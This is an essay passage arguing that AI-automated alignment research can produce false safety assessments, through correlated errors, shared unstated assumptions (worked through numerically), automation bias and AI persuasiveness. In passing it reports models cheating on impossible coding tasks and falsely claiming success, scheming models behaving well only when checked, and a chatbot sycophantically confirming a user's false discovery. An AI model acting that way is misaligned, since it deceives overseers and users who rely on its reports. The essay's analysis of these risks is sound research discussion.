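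AI systems may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. This mistake is trivial to fix once somebody notices it, but others may be harder to spot. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from wording that no human reviewer would think to check.

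Another reason is that AI systems have more in common with each other than human researchers do. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and may share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It found that this happens much more often when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies used set questions, and errors in open-ended research may not follow the same pattern. Still, the results are a good reason to expect a second AI reviewer to add less than an independent reviewer would.

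The volume of AI research makes dependencies harder to trace, because a safety assessment might cite thousands of results. It also puts reviewers under pressure to hurry, and some respond by using AI themselves. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate that AI assisted at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR in 2024. Papers that received such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and for borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points. The researchers had to infer which reviews involved AI. In a larger analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, the apparently AI-written reviews were more lenient towards weaker papers. If the same is true of alignment research, peer review becomes less reliable as the amount of work to review increases.

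The last reason, described earlier, is that AI systems may offer arguments people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments depend on rules of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read.

Much of this is prediction, but Bowkis and colleagues list errors that current models already make, including convincing but false mathematical proofs. They also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still relatively easy to catch. They worry about what happens when similar systems work on tasks that have no answer key.

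### Why trial and error may not correct them

Scientists have often believed false things, but physics has progressed anyway because later experiments exposed the errors. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively. They think alignment research could at some point consist mostly of incorrect results without anyone being able to tell.

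People who make AI more capable can more easily find out whether their ideas work, even when their tasks are fuzzy. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin gives the example of writing a good document about company culture. Nobody can grade the document directly, but a company can eventually see whether its profits improve. With a bad idea for making models safe, however, people may discover the flaw only when a powerful system does something catastrophic.

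A reader of Griffin's note is less worried, because AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with shrinking gaps between successive models. If each model differs only slightly from the last, developers may see small failures before large ones and correct their methods in time. They have already done this with models that cheated on tests or turned hostile after flawed training.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* answers that these were the easy cases, because people could easily verify that the models were misaligned. This seems right as far as it goes. Small steps help with mistakes that lead to visible misbehaviour, but much less with a mistaken belief about a model that behaves well whenever it expects a check, since each new version would appear to confirm the belief.

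### How ten sound papers can support a false conclusion

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. The papers are very reassuring if treated as independent. But they might all depend on one theory, such as the persona selection model, an account of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could be invalid.

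Bowkis and colleagues don't quantify this effect, but an invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose each paper has a 0.9 probability of being reassuring if the model is not scheming and a 0.3 probability if it is. One reassuring paper then favours "not scheming" by 3 to 1. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring papers favour it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers can't detect scheming, and each comes out reassuring 90% of the time either way. The chance of ten reassuring papers is

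- 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the model is not scheming, and
- 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%, if it is.

The ratio falls to about 5 to 1, so someone who began with even odds should be about 83% confident that the model isn't scheming, instead of 99.998%. A one-in-six chance of scheming would look like one in 59,050.

More papers don't help. For *n* reassuring papers and an assumption with probability *q* of being false, the ratio is

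1 / [*q* + (1 − *q*)/3*ⁿ*],

which can never exceed 1/*q*.

| Reassuring papers | Odds if independent | Odds with the shared assumption | Chance of no scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 | 83% |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 | 5.0 to 1 | 83% |

Caveats in each paper don't solve the problem either. Suppose every paper states the 20% risk and correctly allows for it, so that each paper favours "not scheming" by 0.9/0.42, or about 2.1 to 1. A reader who multiplies ten of these ratios gets about 2,041 to 1, which is wrong because she has treated one risk as ten separate ones.

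Banks that held mortgage-backed securities before 2008 had a similar problem. Analysts had used data from years when house prices mostly rose to estimate how often home loans would default together. When prices fell across the United States, far more loans defaulted at once than the analysts had estimated.

By the same calculation, spreading the papers across two assumptions or testing the original one would help far more than adding another 90 papers of the same kind. If five papers rested on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, the ratio would rise to about 24 to 1, enough to raise even odds to a 96% probability. If the team instead tested the original assumption and cut its chance of being false to 2%, the ratio would be about 50 to 1.

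In practice, nobody knows *q*, and people may not notice the assumption. Readers can easily see when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model, but it is harder to see when ten papers rely on the same unstated assumption about how models work. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

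An assessor could use only a handful of papers, which would have simpler connections. But if an AI agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Safety engineers have proposed drawing the dependencies between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities, which at least makes people write down the connections they know about.

### From a lead to a reason for deployment

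The honesty idea from the earlier invented example could become a shared assumption of this kind without anyone deciding to rely on it.

The team at first treats the idea as a lead and spends a week testing whether one internal pattern underlies the model's honesty on different subjects. The results are good, and the team accurately records that the idea held up on new subjects.

A second team builds a lie detector from the internal pattern, the best candidate available. The detector works well on questions with known answers. A third team switches to it because checking a model's answers by hand is slow, and other teams follow. A year later, ten papers use the detector and report no sign of deception in the company's next model. The person compiling the safety assessment sees ten consistent results from different authors, and the company deploys the model.

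The third team began to rely on the idea when it stopped checking answers by hand, which seemed at the time like a choice of software. Each team could cite earlier successful tests, and none decided to make a deployment depend on the original idea.

But those tests could never have made the idea more than 25% likely to be right, because they used only questions that somebody could check. The ten papers therefore share an assumption that is at least 75% likely to be false. With *q* = 0.75, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, which raises a 50% probability to 57%. Even that may be too high, because the formula treats the assumption as unrelated to whether the model is scheming, and a scheming model is especially likely to be honest only where it expects a check.

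Caveats can get lost in the same way. Chen and colleagues state that they didn't test whether their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and that their methods might harm abilities they didn't measure. They also warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Someone who reads only that "automated methods reduced deception", in a summary of a summary, won't learn about these limits.

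Individuals can drift in the same way. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and then came to rely on it more and more. When two of them got stuck, they used more AI instead of repairing their own understanding. One couldn't work out alone what had gone wrong and got a clear explanation from a newer model. The other had used AI for unfamiliar parts of a project and found it hard to tell whether its many simultaneous changes were on the right track. These are personal accounts from students, so they can't show how common the pattern is among researchers, but alignment researchers will also use AI most for the work they know least about.

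### How AI advice affects people's judgement

The drift would be less dangerous if people gradually learned which AI advice to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn this only with feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. Some had an AI adviser that started with a record of always being right, and others had one that started with a record of always being wrong.

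When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants in the first experiment were undergraduates, and the questions were deliberately difficult. Other students who had tried them alone got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Alignment researchers know their subject far better than that, but on a hard-to-supervise task they too have poor judgement and no answer key, the same conditions in which participants failed to learn which adviser to trust.

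AI systems can also be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

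The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been that they said more. They averaged 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners also had almost no sense of when they were hearing falsehoods, since the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up.

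The listeners were members of the public, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade them, so the results don't show that an ordinary research assistant would mislead experts. Knowledge of an issue also protected people a little, since the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0 among the less informed. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a company might decide whether to deploy a system within days of reading a long, confidently written safety report.

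*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This is encouraging because it supports the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but the results are preliminary and help mainly against a model that is lying. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with honest mistakes. A model that believes a false claim would have the same advantage in arguing for it as a model defending the truth.

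Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it, could make reviewers more likely to miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when they had a more favourable attitude to AI, or when correcting it took extra effort. Effort could have the same effect on reviewers of alignment arguments, which take a great deal of work to check.

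Experts doing their own jobs may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Experiments with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. Some readers are instead biased against AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites an experiment in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-written. This suspicion protects people only while they know where an idea came from. In the honesty example, the label would probably disappear once the idea became software that everybody used.

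A first suggestion can also influence people who don't trust its source. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. The evidence on AI advice is less direct but consistent with this. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on AI advisers from the start and stopped only when they saw evidence of mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit that they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A researcher who writes down her own estimate before asking an AI system for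 one can at least see how far the AI's estimate moved hers.

Some people have become convinced of discoveries that weren't real. In 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who talked to ChatGPT for three weeks and came to believe he had invented a new kind of mathematics. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance each time. He gave up the belief after describing his work to Google's Gemini, which hadn't been part of the conversation and rated the discovery as very unlikely to be real.

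Brooks was not a mathematician, and a single case can't show how often this happens. A professional could have found the problem quickly, as professionals did with the false proofs that Bowkis and colleagues mention. But an alignment researcher with a new theory of how agents form goals may have nobody to ask who can tell whether it is right. Asking a second AI system that hasn't seen the conversation is still a sensible precaution, though it is less useful if both systems share the same mistaken idea.

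### Whether human research is any safer

Defenders of AI research can reply that human research has all the same faults. People also write to please reviewers, publish more than anyone can read, and share assumptions with their colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that the faults will be worse in AI research.

They give reasons for that claim but no measurement. To get one, they suggest an exercise in which an agent hides errors in a set of papers and a team with AI assistance tries to find them. Planted errors may differ from accidental ones, so a good comparison would also need the same reviewers to check human-written papers. The result could favour AI. Kulkarni's system, for example, found a flaw in a paper he had co-written six years earlier. If AI systems find more hidden errors than they add, research as a whole will become more reliable.

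The reply is a good objection to treating human research as a safe default, but it gives little reason to trust AI research. A company that deploys a scheming model because of misleading papers faces the same danger whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Evaluating conceptual work of either kind depends on people thinking the question over, which Carlsmith calls "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

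Another critic of the paper thinks people will discount AI research. If they know that some of it is wrong but not which parts, they will change their minds less in response to it. The main loss would then be productivity, and millions of AI-written papers might be worth only thousands of human ones.

Discounting helps, but it has to cover the body of evidence as a whole. Suppose a cautious reader treats each of the ten reassuring papers as favouring "not scheming" by only 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Multiplied together, the ten papers still give odds of about 58 to 1, when the correct figure is 5 to 1, and 100 papers would make her practically certain. She would do better to estimate how likely the papers are to fail together and limit her confidence accordingly, however many there are.

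### Leads, and the risk of doing without them

A stronger objection is that the argument applies to relying on ideas and gives little reason not to use them as leads. This is mostly correct, because the harm in Bowkis and colleagues' account comes from a false safety assessment, and a team that drops an idea after a failed test never makes that assessment. As discussed earlier, wrong ideas that pass their tests reduce the value of a large search. The harm they cause depends on what people do next.

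Leads can still do harm, because they affect which evidence researchers collect. If an AI system suggests 30 experiments on honesty and all of them use questions with answer keys, the team can run every one properly and still learn nothing about honesty on questions without answer keys. A proposed metric is even riskier, because once researchers start to optimise against it, any flaw in it affects all their later results.

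A team can make it easier to see when an untested idea has gone from a lead to something other work relies on. For each such idea, the team could list the later results that would fail if the idea were false, and update the list whenever another team builds on it. In the honesty example, the list would have grown from one experiment to ten papers, and the assessor would have seen that all ten results depended on the same assumption. This only works for assumptions that somebody has noticed.

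The remaining reply is that avoiding AI ideas is also dangerous, because a company that depends on scarce human labour may still lack a sound alignment method when it is ready to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues don't compare the two risks, because their aim is to explain how automation could fail.

The comparison depends on what a company does when it knows that it has no solution. Suppose the possible outcomes by the time a dangerous model is ready are as follows, with invented numbers:

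| | Without AI ideas | With AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a sound method | 20% | 40% |
| It has no sound method and knows it | 75% | 40% |
| It trusts an unsound method | 5% | 20% |

In this example, AI ideas double the chance of success but quadruple the chance of false confidence. If the company always holds the model back when it knows it has no sound method, AI ideas raise the chance of an unsafe deployment from 5% to 20%. If it always deploys anyway, perhaps because a competitor is about to, they lower that chance from 80% to 60%. Using AI ideas is as risky as not using them if the company would deploy about 43% of the time when it knows it has no sound method.

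People therefore have more reason to fear misleading ideas if they expect companies to stop when they lack a solution, and more reason to want every available idea if they expect companies to press on. Better checking would narrow this disagreement. If the company could recognise enough unsound methods to reduce its chance of false confidence with AI ideas to 5%, using the ideas would never be the riskier choice. Stricter checks would probably reject some sound methods too, but the ideas would still reduce the risk of a knowing deployment as long as the chance of having a sound method stayed above 20%.
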